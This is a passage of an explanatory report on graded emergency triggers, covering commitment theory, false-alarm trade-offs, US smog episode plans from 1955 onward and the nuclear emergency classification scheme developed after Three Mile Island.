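# Graded emergency triggers in air quality, nuclear safety and AI: whether they were honored, gamed or revised

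## What a graded trigger is and why it is fixed in advance

As Delhi's air quality index rises past fixed levels, a government commission must order stricter measures, from dust control on the roads to a halt to most construction and, at the top level, a ban on many diesel trucks entering the city. Officials set the levels and the measures well in advance, in a public plan.

A graded emergency trigger is a rule, written in advance, that links each of several levels of danger to a set response, with more severe responses at higher levels. American authorities began using such rules against smog in the 1950s. Nuclear regulators built them into plant emergency plans after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and since 2023 the companies that build the most advanced AI models have written "capability thresholds" that work in much the same way.

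A graded trigger has five parts. The *indicator* is the quantity or condition that somebody monitors, such as a pollution index, a radiation reading or a test score. The *threshold* is the value of the indicator at which a level begins. The *declaring authority* is the person or body that must announce that the danger has reached that level. The *prescribed response* is what must then happen, such as closing schools, evacuating a district or stopping work. The *rule for standing down* sets when the response ends, for instance after the indicator has stayed below the threshold for a full day. This rule is easy to overlook, but without it an authority can call off an alert at the first dip in the readings, or leave one running for months because nobody wants to be responsible for lifting it.

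Triggers differ in how much they leave to the declaring authority. Under an automatic trigger, the measures follow once the reading crosses the threshold, and the authority only has to announce the crossing. Under a discretionary trigger, crossing the threshold permits a declaration, but someone still has to decide whether to make one. Many plans fall in between, with phrases such as "if conditions are likely to persist" that make an apparently automatic rule depend on a judgment about the weather. The wording matters when judging what officials did, because waiting breaks an automatic rule but may be allowed under a discretionary one.

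Triggers also differ in whether they use a measured value, a forecast or a precursor condition. A measured value rests on fact, but by the time a monitor shows bad air, people have been breathing it. A forecast gives earlier warning but is sometimes wrong. In the Sacramento region of California, the local alert program, Spare The Air, issues an alert when the index for smog "is forecast to meet or exceed 126", so that residents know before the air gets bad. Nuclear plants rely heavily on precursor conditions, which come before the harm. An *emergency action level* (EAL) is an observable plant condition or instrument reading, set in advance, that places the plant in an emergency class. Operators who see cooling water falling can declare an emergency before any radiation leaves the building.

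### The units

Most air quality triggers use an Air Quality Index (AQI), a single number computed from the concentrations of several pollutants. Agencies usually score each pollutant separately and report the worst score. The US Environmental Protection Agency's index covers particles, ozone, carbon monoxide, nitrogen dioxide and sulfur dioxide (EPA, 2024). Under EPA rules, a score up to 50 is "good", 51 to 100 is "moderate", 101 to 150 is "unhealthy for sensitive groups", 151 to 200 is "unhealthy", 201 to 300 is "very unhealthy", and anything higher is "hazardous". Most modern alerts are due to PM2.5, airborne particles smaller than 2.5 micrometers, which agencies measure in micrograms per cubic meter of air.

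The same AQI number can describe different air in different countries or years, because each country sets its own scale and revises it from time to time. In May 2024, EPA changed some of its PM2.5 breakpoints, the concentrations that separate one band from the next. China's daily PM2.5 limit was previously 75 micrograms, according to Air Quality News' *China tightens ambient air quality standards*. Tsinghua University's *When the New National Standards Meet the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) gives the new limit as 60 from March 2026 and 50 from 2031, with the top of the "good" band falling to match. A day at 70 micrograms therefore counted as good in February 2026 but not in April. Any alert tied to such an index changes with it, even if the alert plan stays the same.

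Nuclear triggers use radiation dose, a measure of absorbed radiation weighted by the biological damage it does. The international unit is the millisievert (mSv). American documents often use the rem, which equals 10 mSv. Natural sources give a typical person roughly 2 to 3 mSv a year. Field instruments show a dose rate, so the total dose depends on how long a person is exposed. Ten hours at 0.1 mSv per hour gives a dose of 1 mSv.

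### Why commit early

Officials in an emergency know more about it than the people who wrote the plan, so limiting their discretion needs a reason. The best-known reason in economics comes from *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977). Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on a certain flood plain, but once houses are there, it is best to protect them with dams and levees. People expect this protection, so they build, and the government ends up paying for levees around houses that should not exist, even though it chose sensibly at each step. Everyone would have been better off if the government had been able to commit to building no levees, or had banned the houses.

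Economists call this *time inconsistency*. The plan that is best beforehand stops being best once others have acted on their expectations. In the two-period version of the model, people choose today's behavior partly by guessing tomorrow's policy. A government that waits until tomorrow to choose that policy takes the behavior as given, so its calculation omits the effect of the later policy on the earlier behavior, multiplied by the effect of that behavior on welfare. Choosing policy one period at a time gives the best result only where this term is zero. The problem can arise even when the government is competent. The Nobel Prize's *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), an account of the work that won the two the economics prize, stresses that the result requires neither a conflict of aims between government and public nor an unforeseen shock.

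The same logic applies to emergencies. A steelworks owner who expects no shutdown order has little reason to install filters or plan for idle days. When the smog comes, a shutdown costs more than it had to, and officials have a better excuse for not ordering it.

Kydland and Prescott wanted rules to be simple, "so it is obvious when a policymaker deviates from the policy", and slow to change except in emergencies. One of their suggestions was that new monetary and fiscal rules take effect only after two years. The exception is sensible enough for monetary policy, but an emergency trigger has to hold in an emergency, which is when the exception would allow it to be changed quickly.

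The economist Thomas Schelling studied a different problem, which is that people's preferences can change at the moment of action. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, describes a traveler who knows that the late movie will be tempting and so asks for a hotel room without a television. Similarly, an official might sincerely want in spring to close the factories on the next bad day, but just as sincerely want to keep them open when that day comes and the factory owners call.

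An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a response causes a loss of C = 1 and fully prevents a harm of H = 20. If the harm has probability p, doing nothing leads to an average loss of p × H, while acting always leads to a loss of C. Acting is better on average once p exceeds C/H, which is 1/20, or 5%. Now suppose the official in charge counts today's loss in full but, under pressure, counts only a quarter of the future harm. The official then treats the harm as 5, so the ratio becomes 1/5 and the order waits until the probability passes 20%. At a probability of 15%, the official would still wait, although inaction leads to an average loss of 3, three times the loss from acting.

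The argument for writing the threshold down in advance is that the same official, asked a year earlier, would set it at 5% instead. The cost of the shutdown would then also be in the future, so the official would shrink both sides of the comparison by the same factor, and the quarters would cancel.

This is not quite Kydland and Prescott's argument, since they say the failure they describe is "not due to myopia". But the two problems can make each other worse. If the steelworks expects the official to be lax and so makes no preparations, doubling the cost of a shutdown to 2, the correct threshold rises to 10% and the official's to 40%.

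Writing a rule down does not by itself bind anyone. Schelling points out that the law will not enforce a promise to oneself, because the person who receives a promise can always release the one who made it, and here they are the same person. An agency or company that can rewrite its own trigger at will is in that position. To bind itself, it needs a second party with standing to object, such as a court, a legislature or an outside regulator. Failing that, it needs a compulsory delay between proposing a change and making it, which Schelling calls political systems' chief safeguard against impetuous decisions. In a later article, *Self-Command in Practice, in Policy, and in a Theory of Rational Choice*, Schelling (1984) recommends bright lines, clear definitions, notice before any relapse and no exceptions, advice that drafters of triggers could adopt almost word for word.

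### The case for discretion

Schelling also sees no reason to assume in advance that binding promises are good in general. He notes that the person who thinks the sleeper should obey the alarm clock is not in bed at the time. Similarly, people who draft emergency plans are not facing closed factories and stranded commuters, and they may be calm partly because they fail to imagine these consequences.

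False alarms are the more practical worry. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the C/H rule, which is standard in weather forecasting, to Aesop's shepherd boy. Answering an alarm costs the village $60, because six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, while losing three sheep worth $200 each costs it $600. The boy should cry wolf when the chance of a wolf is at least 10%, so as many as nine in ten of his alarms may be false, but the villagers in the fable stop coming long before that.

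Roulston and Smith then let compliance depend on the threshold. In their simplest version, 30% of people act on warnings if the threshold is 30%, 60% act if it is 60%, and forecasts of every probability are equally common. The best threshold for a cheap precaution then rises to about 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office was using for its early warnings of severe weather. The illustrative 5% case above also comes out at 58%. This version assumes a very distrustful public. With milder distrust, and a cost only a hundredth of the loss, the best threshold is nearer 30%, which is still far above 1%. So when an official holds back a warning at 15%, the delay alone does not show whether the official is giving in to pressure or trying to keep the public willing to act when the danger is greater.

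Studies disagree on how much false alarms erode trust. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004 and found that a one-standard-deviation rise in an area's share of false alarms raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) drew on four surveys with 4,162 respondents in the Southeast and found that a county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether residents took protective action. It also notes that, on average, 75% of US tornado warnings are false alarms. Deaths are stronger evidence than survey answers, but places with many false alarms may differ in ways the regression missed. Correct alarms can also lose their effect when repeated. *Days of haze* (Graff Zivin and Neidell, 2008) found that when Southern California had smog alerts two days in a row, the public's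 response had largely gone by the second day. The paper's explanation was that people find it harder to keep putting off their plans, and a short break from alerts restored the response.

This matters more for advice than for orders, because inspectors can close a factory even if its owner no longer believes the alerts, but nobody can make a whole city stay indoors.

An authority that mainly fears catastrophe also has reason to set its threshold lower, and accept more false alarms, than the average-cost rule allows. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, works through a hazard that strikes on one day in thirty and costs a tenth of the loss to guard against. The forecaster should accept false alarms on about 8% of the harmless days to minimize average losses, but on about 23% to keep the very bad months from being ruinous.

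Thresholds cannot settle cases that their drafters did not foresee. For example, if smoke from a distant wildfire pushes PM2.5 to the top level, the plan closes local factories that contribute almost nothing to the problem. A reasonable compromise is to make the response binding by default and let the authority depart from it only if it gives written reasons, so that outsiders can at least see and dispute the departure.

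### How triggers fail

Officials have *honored* a trigger if, when its conditions were met, they declared the right level on time and the prescribed measures then took place. They can fail to honor it in five ways.

1. The declaration comes late, at too low a level, or not at all.
2. The authority declares the level, but the measures stay on paper: trucks keep moving, or the inspectors never arrive.
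3. Somebody games the readings, changing the number, the place or time of measurement, or the reported compliance without reducing the danger. Washing the street around a monitor is one way to do it.
4. The authority revises the threshold or the response under pressure. Revision as such is no failure. An openly adopted change can go in either direction and may rest on better science, so the timing and the stated reasons count for a lot. A threshold that moves just as the indicator reaches it deserves suspicion.
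5. The threshold could never have worked, because it sits so high that the harm arrives first, or because nobody can measure the indicator in time. Officials can follow a rule like this to the letter and protect no one.

Several of these involve political pressure, which here means pressure from anyone with a stake in the response other than the danger itself. Officials may want to protect a summit, a career or a city's reputation. Industry loses money in shutdowns. The public pushes both ways, resenting driving bans but also complaining when nobody warned them. Neighboring cities and competing firms add to the pressure, because whoever stops work alone loses ground to those who continue.

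## American smog alerts and federal episode plans, 1955 to 1980

Los Angeles County founded the country's first air pollution control program in 1947, according to *The Southland's War on Smog* (1997), a history by South Coast AQMD, the region's present smog agency. By 1955 the county's Air Pollution Control District had a staged smog alert system based on ozone, an irritating gas that forms when sunlight acts on exhaust and refinery fumes. *Smog alert* (lmharnisch, 2007) gives the stages from a 1957 newspaper: 0.5 parts of ozone per million parts of air (ppm) for the first, 1.0 for the second and 1.5 for the third, when the governor could declare a state of emergency.

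On September 13, 1955, ozone reached 0.9 ppm in the industrial town of Vernon, just short of the 1.0 ppm that triggered the second stage. The mayor told the police to enforce the district's rules, and for the first time officers stopped residents from burning rubbish in their yards. Inspectors stood by at the oil refineries to close them if needed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California Retrospective* (2015). TIME's *How to Fight Radicals* reported at the time that if the smog got worse, officials planned to shut every refinery and possibly halt gasoline sales. Ozone never reached the second stage, so they did neither. A "Smog Red" alert later that month banned all open burning but only urged industry and the public to use cars and trucks less, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Officials issue first ‘Smog Red’ alert*. In practice, the compulsory part of the first stage fell mostly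 on people with backyard incinerators.

By mid-1957 the district had still not called a second or third stage, largely because the thresholds were so high. The top stage began at 1.5 ppm, the level at which health officials feared disaster. Clarence Mills, a doctor at the University of Cincinnati, wanted the first stage set at 0.2. When somebody objected that this would keep the county on alert for most of the year, Mills replied, "That's the way it should be." On the worst day of 1955, ozone probably went well past 0.6 ppm, which federal regulators later set as the level of "significant harm," but the smog still counted as first-stage. The exact figure is uncertain. South Coast AQMD's *History of Air Pollution Control in Southern California* (1997) gives the downtown station's record as 0.68, while lmharnisch gives 0.85 downtown that day.

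In April 1974 the region's agencies adopted a new three-stage system. The third stage, triggered at 0.50 ppm of ozone, let each county halt nearly all commercial, industrial and recreational activity. On June 27, ozone in Upland, east of Los Angeles, reached 0.51 ppm, causing the last third-stage episode in the United States. "We did not yet have a plan to deal with this type of emergency," the county district's meteorologist, Mel Zeldin, said later. Governor Ronald Reagan asked people to drive less and more slowly. A cement works and a steel mill voluntarily cut some operations, and the county parked its own vehicles and closed the municipal swimming pools. Cooler, windier weather cleared the air over the next several days.

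A year later the state changed the thresholds because California had just adopted a new standard method for measuring ozone, using ultraviolet light, and the old second- and third-stage thresholds no longer matched the instruments. Los Angeles County accepted new values of 0.35 and 0.50 ppm but could not adopt them quickly under its own procedures. The California Air Resources Board's *Resolution 75-41* (1975) therefore amended the county's rule with immediate effect and without the usual 30 days' notice, on the grounds that dangerous levels "may be exceeded any day". The first-stage threshold was now 0.20 ppm, the figure Mills had asked for, and the Los Angeles basin had 118 first-stage alerts that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bad air days*.

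### The federal ladder

The Clean Air Act of 1970 led to similar plans across the country. The economic case for them was that the worst days occur only when weather makes the air stagnate. The Illinois Pollution Control Board reasoned that once ordinary emissions had been cut, special controls on the remaining bad days might cost far less than "controlling for the worst day every day."

Subpart H of 40 CFR Part 51, the federal regulations on state air plans, classifies regions by how polluted their air is. The more polluted regions must have a contingency plan with at least two stages, a public announcement at each stage, and specified emission controls (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). In the most polluted regions, the plan must prevent pollution from reaching the significant harm levels. Appendix L provides a model plan with three stages (alert, warning and emergency), which states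 may adopt or replace with an equivalent.

The table shows the graded triggers for airborne particles, as 24-hour averages in micrograms per cubic meter. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *7009.1060 Table 1* (2000) preserves the original values, which covered particles of nearly all sizes. The measures and the later values, which cover only PM10 (particles smaller than 10 micrometers), come from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Example Regulations for Prevention of Air Pollution Emergency Episodes* (2013).

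| Level | All particles | PM10 | Heavy industry | Drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 375 | 350 | Substantial cuts, by postponing production | Should avoid unnecessary trips |
| Warning | 625 | 420 | Maximum cuts, even at some economic hardship; plants that can stop quickly do so | Must share cars or use public transport |
| Emergency | 875 | 500 | Stop all emissions that can stop without injury or damage to equipment | May not drive, except in emergencies with police approval |
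| Significant harm | 1,000 | 600 | The level the plan exists to prevent | |

At the emergency level, schools, banks, government offices and most shops also close. No American city routinely does this, and a state director seems unlikely to order it based on a single monitor's reading.

The director has some room for judgment. Besides a high reading, declaring a stage requires weather that is likely to keep pollution at that level, or push it higher, for another twelve hours. For ozone, the problem must instead be likely to recur within a day. Factories write their own standby plans in advance, and the director can reject a weak one. A declared stage lasts until its criteria no longer hold, and then the next lower stage takes effect.

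The change to PM10 also narrowed the gap between the trigger levels. The significant harm level used to be 2.7 times the alert level and is now 1.7 times. The two measures cover different particles, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but pollution now needs a smaller proportional rise to get from the alert level, where the first compulsory cuts begin, to the level those cuts are supposed to prevent.

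If a state failed to announce an episode, the EPA would announce it instead, under a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (1972). Section 303 of the Act, as Congress wrote it in 1970, went further. It allowed the head of the EPA to ask a federal court to stop a polluter at once, given evidence of "imminent and substantial endangerment" to health and evidence that state and local authorities had not acted. The section set no pollution threshold, and it used the word "may", so the head of the EPA was not required to go to court.

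### Birmingham, November 1971

The first use of that power came in Birmingham, Alabama, a steel city. *Another Look at the Air Pollution Crisis in Birmingham* (Walpole, 1974) gives the fullest timetable. James Walpole represented the Justice Department in the case and was answering a critic, so this is a participant's account, though it gives specific times and readings.

On November 16, with a layer of warm air trapping smoke over the city, two particle measurements came in at 722 and 771, above the warning level of 625. Forecasters expected the conditions to last at least two more days. The Jefferson County Department of Health wrote to 23 companies suggesting cuts of about 60%. The companies promised very little in reply, and some of the largest gave no estimate. The next day's readings were 728, 758 and 725.

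Nobody in Alabama could order the plants to do more. The county's regulations gave it no emergency authority. A new state law provided for an air pollution commission, but its membership was incomplete. *A Toast To Clean Air*, by the Birmingham clean-air group GASP, attributes this to Governor George Wallace, who was in no hurry to appoint members.

Federal and local officials met on November 17 and agreed to act. Early that evening, the EPA asked the Justice Department to go to court. Section 303 set no numerical threshold, so the lawyers needed a doctor to supply one. The doctor swore that readings above 700 for two consecutive days would endanger a significant part of the population. At about 1 a.m. on November 18, Judge Sam Pointer read the papers at home and signed an order requiring the companies to eliminate nearly all their particle emissions, slowly enough to protect their equipment.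 U.S. Steel, for instance, had to stop feeding its open-hearth furnaces but could keep them hot. The lawyers telephoned all 23 companies between 2:30 and 5 a.m.

Between one and two days had passed since the first readings above the warning level, but the legal work took only about seven hours. Most of the remaining time went to asking the companies to act voluntarily and establishing that no local body could compel them.

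The plants shut down for about a day. Then the trapped air began to move and it rained, and the particle count fell to 217. At the hearing on November 19 the government asked the judge to lift the order. Walpole credits the weather with ending the emergency. Because the plants closed at almost the same time, there is no way to tell how much the order helped.

The companies' lawyers were furious that the judge had acted without hearing them. Doug Rendleman, a law professor at the University of Alabama, took up their complaint and wrote that the order could look like a "dragnet, obtained at midnight by arbitrary government bureaucrats". Walpole answered that court rules allow such orders in urgent cases, and that the same 23 companies had received the county's letters earlier in the week. That seems a fair answer on whether the companies were surprised. Rendleman also conceded that without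 the EPA nobody could have acted, but argued that proper state plans should make federal intervention unnecessary. *First Use of the Federal Clean Air Act's Emergency Authority* (Pate, Hardy and colleagues, 1974) describes how Jefferson County later wrote local plans for cutting emissions in an episode.

### Pittsburgh, November 1975

When stagnant air settled over the Pittsburgh area from November 16 to 20, 1975, Allegheny County's Bureau of Air Pollution Control already had emergency responsibilities. U.S. Steel was again the largest source of pollution in the Monongahela Valley, the worst-hit part of the county.

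A 90-page EPA report found that the agencies' response was acceptable "under the circumstances". It also found that the bureau could not respond adequately to such a severe episode because the plans for what each plant should cut were inadequate or missing. Parts of U.S. Steel's operations had no approved plan for the various stages. *Same as It Ever Was*, by Pittsburgh's Group Against Smog and Pollution (GASP, unrelated to Birmingham's GASP), quotes these findings and the group's own 1976 verdict that the bureau had "surrendered to U.S. Steel pressure". The county issued a statement criticizing the EPA report.

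GASP's history does not record which stage the county declared or when it first asked for cuts, so we cannot compare the delay with Birmingham's. The failure is still clear, because officials who declare the right stage on time have nothing specific to order if the plant's plan was never approved. GASP complained that the bureau's job in an emergency was to carry out agreed plans, not to "beg and plead for cut backs". Officials in Birmingham had also started by begging four years earlier, when the excuse was that the law was new.

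An EPA study attributed 14 excess deaths to the episode, meaning deaths beyond the number expected for those days. The estimate is rough because, in a county of more than a million people, well over a hundred die in any five-day period, and chance alone can change that number by a dozen or so.

The fights of the 1970s were about who could make a steel company cut production and how much notice they had to give. Researchers did not test American air quality monitors for manipulation until decades later.

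### Fewer emergencies, older plans

Section 303 remained an unusual remedy. After Congress amended it in 1977, the EPA sent its staff a guide, *Initiation of Administrative and Civil Action Under Section 303*, to encourage "greater use" of the power.

Meanwhile, permanent controls were replacing emergency measures. Los Angeles had banned backyard incinerators in 1958, making permanent a restriction that police first enforced during a smog emergency. Catalytic converters and limits on factories did much more to reduce smog. By 1999 the region's highest ozone reading was little more than a third of the 1955 record, according to the Los Angeles Times (1999). In 1990 officials added a health advisory at 0.15 ppm, below the existing alert levels, after evidence mounted that smog harmed healthy adults at lower levels than they had thought.

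The higher alert stages got less attention. The Code of Federal Regulations notes that federal reviewers once found that the Los Angeles area's rule had no way to put its second- and third-stage ozone plans into effect if the smog had not been forecast. Mississippi submitted its episode rule to the EPA in February 1972 and did not submit a revision until November 2016, according to the dates printed in its *Regulations for the Prevention of Air Pollution Emergency Episodes* (1972). The federal model still had no levels for PM2.5 in 2013.

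Allegheny County's own episode criteria had the same gap until September 2021, when the county adopted a new rule for the Monongahela (Mon) Valley. A long spell of trapped air, with six straight days above the federal PM2.5 standard, had revived the arguments of 1975. EPA's *Air Plan Approval; Pennsylvania; Allegheny County Open Burning Revision* (2024) describes the rule's two levels. The health department must issue a watch when it forecasts a 24-hour PM2.5 average above 35 micrograms somewhere in the valley. It must issue a warning when an official monitor has already recorded such an average and the weather is likely to hold for another day. The threshold is set at the federal health standard and changes when that standard does.

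The rule covers about 18 plants. This time, every plant then covered had an approved plan for cutting emissions by October 2023. The EPA's approval in 2024 also made the rule enforceable by the federal government.

The rule's weakness is that the larger emission cuts don't begin until a warning, which requires a full day's average above the standard. During a watch, plants mainly check that their equipment is working properly. PennFuture (2021), an environmental group, objected to this in the draft rule and asked the county to rewrite the trigger, saying that "prolonged periods of harmful exceedances" were inevitable.

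The county has used the rule, though. It issued a warning on November 7, 2021, within weeks of adopting the rule, and was still issuing warnings in 2026. The July 16 warning from the Allegheny County Health Department (2026) came with a "Code Maroon" alert, the color for hazardous air. WPXI's *Certain Allegheny County companies warned to reduce emissions until air quality improves* (2026) reported that the November 18 warning came with only a Code Orange, three bands lower. Both alerts led to the same level of action under the rule, which has nothing above a warning. For anything worse, the county would have to use its separate power to issue emergency orders.

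According to the Tribune-Review, U.S. Steel says it now often uses its own weather forecasts to start warning-level cuts before the county issues even a watch. If so, the company, which had no approved plan for parts of its works in 1975, now often acts before the trigger is reached. In its July notice, the county told companies to cut back but gave no figures for how much they had cut, so residents mostly have to rely on the company's own account.

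## Three Mile Island and the four-class nuclear emergency scale, 1979 to 2026

Allegheny County has to record a full day of bad air before its larger emission cuts begin. An accident can destroy a nuclear reactor in a few hours, as one did at Three Mile Island, on the other side of Pennsylvania, on March 28, 1979.

Three Mile Island lies in the Susquehanna River, about ten miles from Harrisburg, the state capital. The plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison, already had an emergency plan with named levels, including a site emergency and, above it, a general emergency. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Emergency Preparedness*, traces emergency action levels back to at least November 1975. (Dave Lochbaum was writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticizes the nuclear industry and its regulator.)

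At about 4 a.m. the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of the second reactor stopped. The reactor shut down within seconds, and a relief valve opened to let off pressure but then stuck open, and cooling water poured out through it. A light on the control panel had gone off, which the operators took to mean that the valve was closed, but this showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. Believing that the reactor held too much water, they cut back the emergency pumps that were refilling it. The leak went on until 6:22, when somebody closed a backup valve. By then the water had fallen below the top of the fuel.

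Nobody declared an emergency during those hours. Then radiation alarms went off around the plant, and just before 7 a.m. the shift supervisor declared a site emergency. At 7:24 the station manager, Gary Miller, raised it to a general emergency. A monitor in the reactor building's dome had just shown 8 rem an hour through lead shielding designed to cut the radiation about a hundredfold.

State and federal officials criticized the company for giving no notice until nearly four hours after the accident began, the American Nuclear Society's magazine reported, but the state's emergency agency got a call after about three hours, at 7:02. The first call to the regional office of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reached an answering service, and staff did not get the message until about 7:45. That afternoon the lieutenant governor told reporters that the company "has given you and us conflicting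 information".

### The wrong 1,200

On Friday, March 30, a helicopter crew measured 1,200 millirem an hour directly above the plant's vent stack. Staff at NRC headquarters near Washington were worried that the plant's tanks of radioactive gas were full and might vent. One of them had just estimated that such a release would expose people on the ground to 1,200 millirem an hour. When staff received the same number from the plant, without a clear account of where the crew had measured it, they took it as confirmation. An NRC official telephoned the state and recommended evacuating people as far as ten miles away.

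The state's own radiation experts objected to this advice because they knew that readings on the ground were far lower than 1,200 millirem an hour. The advice would have been reasonable if that reading had come from ground level, since a person exposed to that rate reaches 1 rem, the dose at which federal guidance now supports evacuation, in 50 minutes. Meanwhile, a county emergency director had gone on the radio to warn that an evacuation might be coming.

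Governor Richard Thornburgh called the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, and then asked people within ten miles to stay indoors instead. Shortly after noon he advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. The advice applied to about 5,000 people, but more than 140,000 left, according to *Incident Chronology at TMI from NRC*, a timeline by Three Mile Island Alert, a local group critical of the plant. Thornburgh did not lift the advice until April 9.

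President Carter's commission of inquiry, under the mathematician John Kemeny, wrote that "an atmosphere of almost total confusion" had dominated the response. The NRC's own inquiry, under the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, concluded that if the backup valve had stayed open on Wednesday morning, much of the fuel would have begun to melt within another 30 to 60 minutes. That would have called for at least a precautionary evacuation. When engineers examined the core in the 1980s, they found that about half of it had melted anyway. Preparations for an evacuation should therefore have begun early on Wednesday, when nobody outside the plant knew of any trouble. The advice to leave came two days later and stemmed from a misunderstood number.

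### The rules of 1980

In 1980 the NRC made emergency planning a condition of running a reactor. Under the new rules, the agency can't license a plant unless it finds "reasonable assurance" that adequate measures can and will protect the public. Plans have to meet 16 standards, one of which requires a standard scheme of emergency classes and action levels.

Detailed planning covers a zone of about ten miles around the plant, where people might have to evacuate or shelter from a passing plume. A second zone, of about 50 miles, is for protecting food and water. The ten-mile distance came from a joint report that the NRC and the EPA issued in December 1978, three months before the accident. Kemeny's commission had doubts about fixed distances and wanted each plant's plans to follow from the kinds of accident that could happen there. The NRC kept the distance but added classes of accident, which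 gave the commission part of what it wanted.

Most American plants base their emergency action levels on a template from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors* (2012) is the sixth revision of this guide, which the NRC has endorsed and each plant adapts to its own equipment. Japan also adopted emergency action levels after the Fukushima accident.

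The scheme tracks three barriers between the fuel and the outside world: the metal cladding around the fuel, the reactor's sealed cooling system and the containment building. It also has thresholds for radiation doses beyond the site boundary. In the table, "threatened" describes a barrier listed as a potential loss in the template.

| Class | Barriers | Dose off site from a release | Main purpose |
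|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | None need be lost | No dose threshold; release at twice the plant's limit for an hour | Get staff ready and notify the authorities |
| Alert | Cladding or cooling system lost or threatened | 10 millirem (0.1 mSv) | Have emergency staff available and keep officials informed |
| Site Area Emergency | Any two lost or threatened | 100 millirem (1 mSv) | Staff the response centers, send out monitoring teams, put evacuation staff in place |
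| General Emergency | Two lost, and the third lost or threatened | 1,000 millirem (10 mSv) | Start the planned protection of the public |

The dose thresholds are 1%, 10% and 100% of an EPA *protective action guide*, the projected dose at which officials should act to protect people. A projected dose is what people would receive if they stayed where they were, not what they have already received. For evacuation or sheltering, the guide is 1 to 5 rem over the first four days.

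Dose thresholds and barrier thresholds give different classifications for Three Mile Island. By the official estimate, nobody at the site boundary could have received as much as 100 millirem from the whole accident, so on dose alone it would rate no higher than an Alert on today's scale. But the state of the barriers points to a General Emergency, because the cladding had failed, the cooling system was open through the stuck valve, and contaminated water had reached a building outside the containment, where it released radioactive gases.

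### Losing power, one step at a time

Loss of electricity is one of the most likely causes of serious reactor damage, because even a reactor that has shut down needs pumps to remove its remaining heat. A plant's safety equipment normally runs on power from the outside grid, with diesel generators as a backup. The template grades the loss of this power in four steps, given here for a plant that is running or still hot.

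1. The plant loses its outside power for 15 minutes. The diesels are running and the reactor is safe, but the plant declares an Unusual Event.
2. Only one source of power is left, for example because one of two diesels has failed. After 15 minutes this is an Alert, since one more failure would leave the safety equipment without power.
3. The last source fails too. After 15 minutes without any alternating current, the plant declares a Site Area Emergency.
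4. The operators conclude that they probably can't restore power within the plant's "coping period", the number of hours for which engineers have calculated that it can manage without. This is a General Emergency, even if the fuel is still intact. Signs that the core is overheating would lead to the same declaration.

None of these steps requires a radiation reading. All the barriers could still be intact when the governor's office learns of a General Emergency. According to the template, the aim is to give state and local officials as much time as possible to protect people. For the same reason, the person in charge should not wait for the 15 minutes or the coping period to run out once it is clear that the limit will be exceeded. The possibility of an unlikely repair does not justify waiting either.

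After Fukushima, where the batteries failed as well as the generators, the template added another trigger for a General Emergency, the highest class. A plant that loses both alternating current and vital battery power for 15 minutes goes straight to that class, because operators can't properly monitor or control the reactor without batteries.

The Vogtle plant in Georgia declared a Site Area Emergency, the third of the four classes, on March 20, 1990. A truck had backed into a support in the switchyard and cut off outside power to one reactor, which was shut down for refueling. One backup diesel generator was disassembled for maintenance, and the other started and then stopped. The plant declared the emergency 20 minutes after losing power and restored power after 36 minutes. By then the water around the fuel had warmed from about 90 to 136 degrees Fahrenheit, but no radiation had escaped.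 The blackout also disabled the plant's main line for notifying state and local officials, which delayed their warning. Under today's template the same event would be an Alert, one class lower, which is a reasonable revision because operators have more time to respond when a reactor is already cold.

### Fifteen minutes, and who decides

A plant must be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the first indications that it has passed an action level, and to notify state and local governments within 15 minutes of declaring it. Sirens and other warnings should reach people in the ten-mile zone within about 15 minutes of officials' decision to use them. The 15-minute limit on declaring an emergency became part of the regulations in 2011, though the NRC had expected plants to meet it for years before.

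Clocks like these would have shortened the delay at Three Mile Island only if the operators had understood what they were seeing. The clocks start when indications are available in the control room, and one indication that morning was a misleading light. Other instruments did show something wrong, so a crew trained to compare readings with a list of action levels would have had a better chance, though it might still have mistaken the leak for something else.

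At a nuclear plant, a company employee declares the emergency, at first usually the senior person on shift, whereas under the smog plans a public official declares the episode and the factories obey. The nuclear company must therefore announce its own failure, usually before anyone outside could know about it. Elected officials then decide whether to evacuate.

The template leaves this person some judgment. They can declare any class whose general definition fits, even if the plant has met no specific threshold, and they should treat a threshold as passed if the plant is about to pass it. But they may not combine conditions to reach a higher class, so two separate conditions at Alert level are still an Alert.

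A reluctant operator could abuse one exception, which is that a plant need not declare an emergency if its crew fixes the problem before anyone has declared it. Suppose the automatic shutdown fails, and so does the automatic start of the backup pumps that supply cooling water. If an operator starts the pumps by hand in time, the plant classifies only the failed shutdown. The Nuclear Energy Institute says that the 15 minutes are "not a 'grace period'" in which to fix things and avoid declaring. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a crew that took 14 minutes was checking its instruments or hoping for a repair.

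If workers discover an emergency only after it has ended, they do not declare it. They report it to the NRC within an hour of finding out and also tell state and local agencies. This avoids sounding sirens and sending out emergency crews needlessly, but the official count of emergencies leaves out some that happened.

The rule for standing down is stricter for a General Emergency, the highest class. A plant can step down from an Alert, or from a Site Area Emergency with no lasting damage, once the condition that triggered it is gone. The template does not provide for stepping down from a General Emergency one class at a time. Instead, the plant ends the emergency and enters a formal recovery.

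### What inspectors found

The NRC grades most of its findings by color, from green for the least serious through white and yellow to red. White means low to moderate safety significance. Nearly all the cases below received a white finding.

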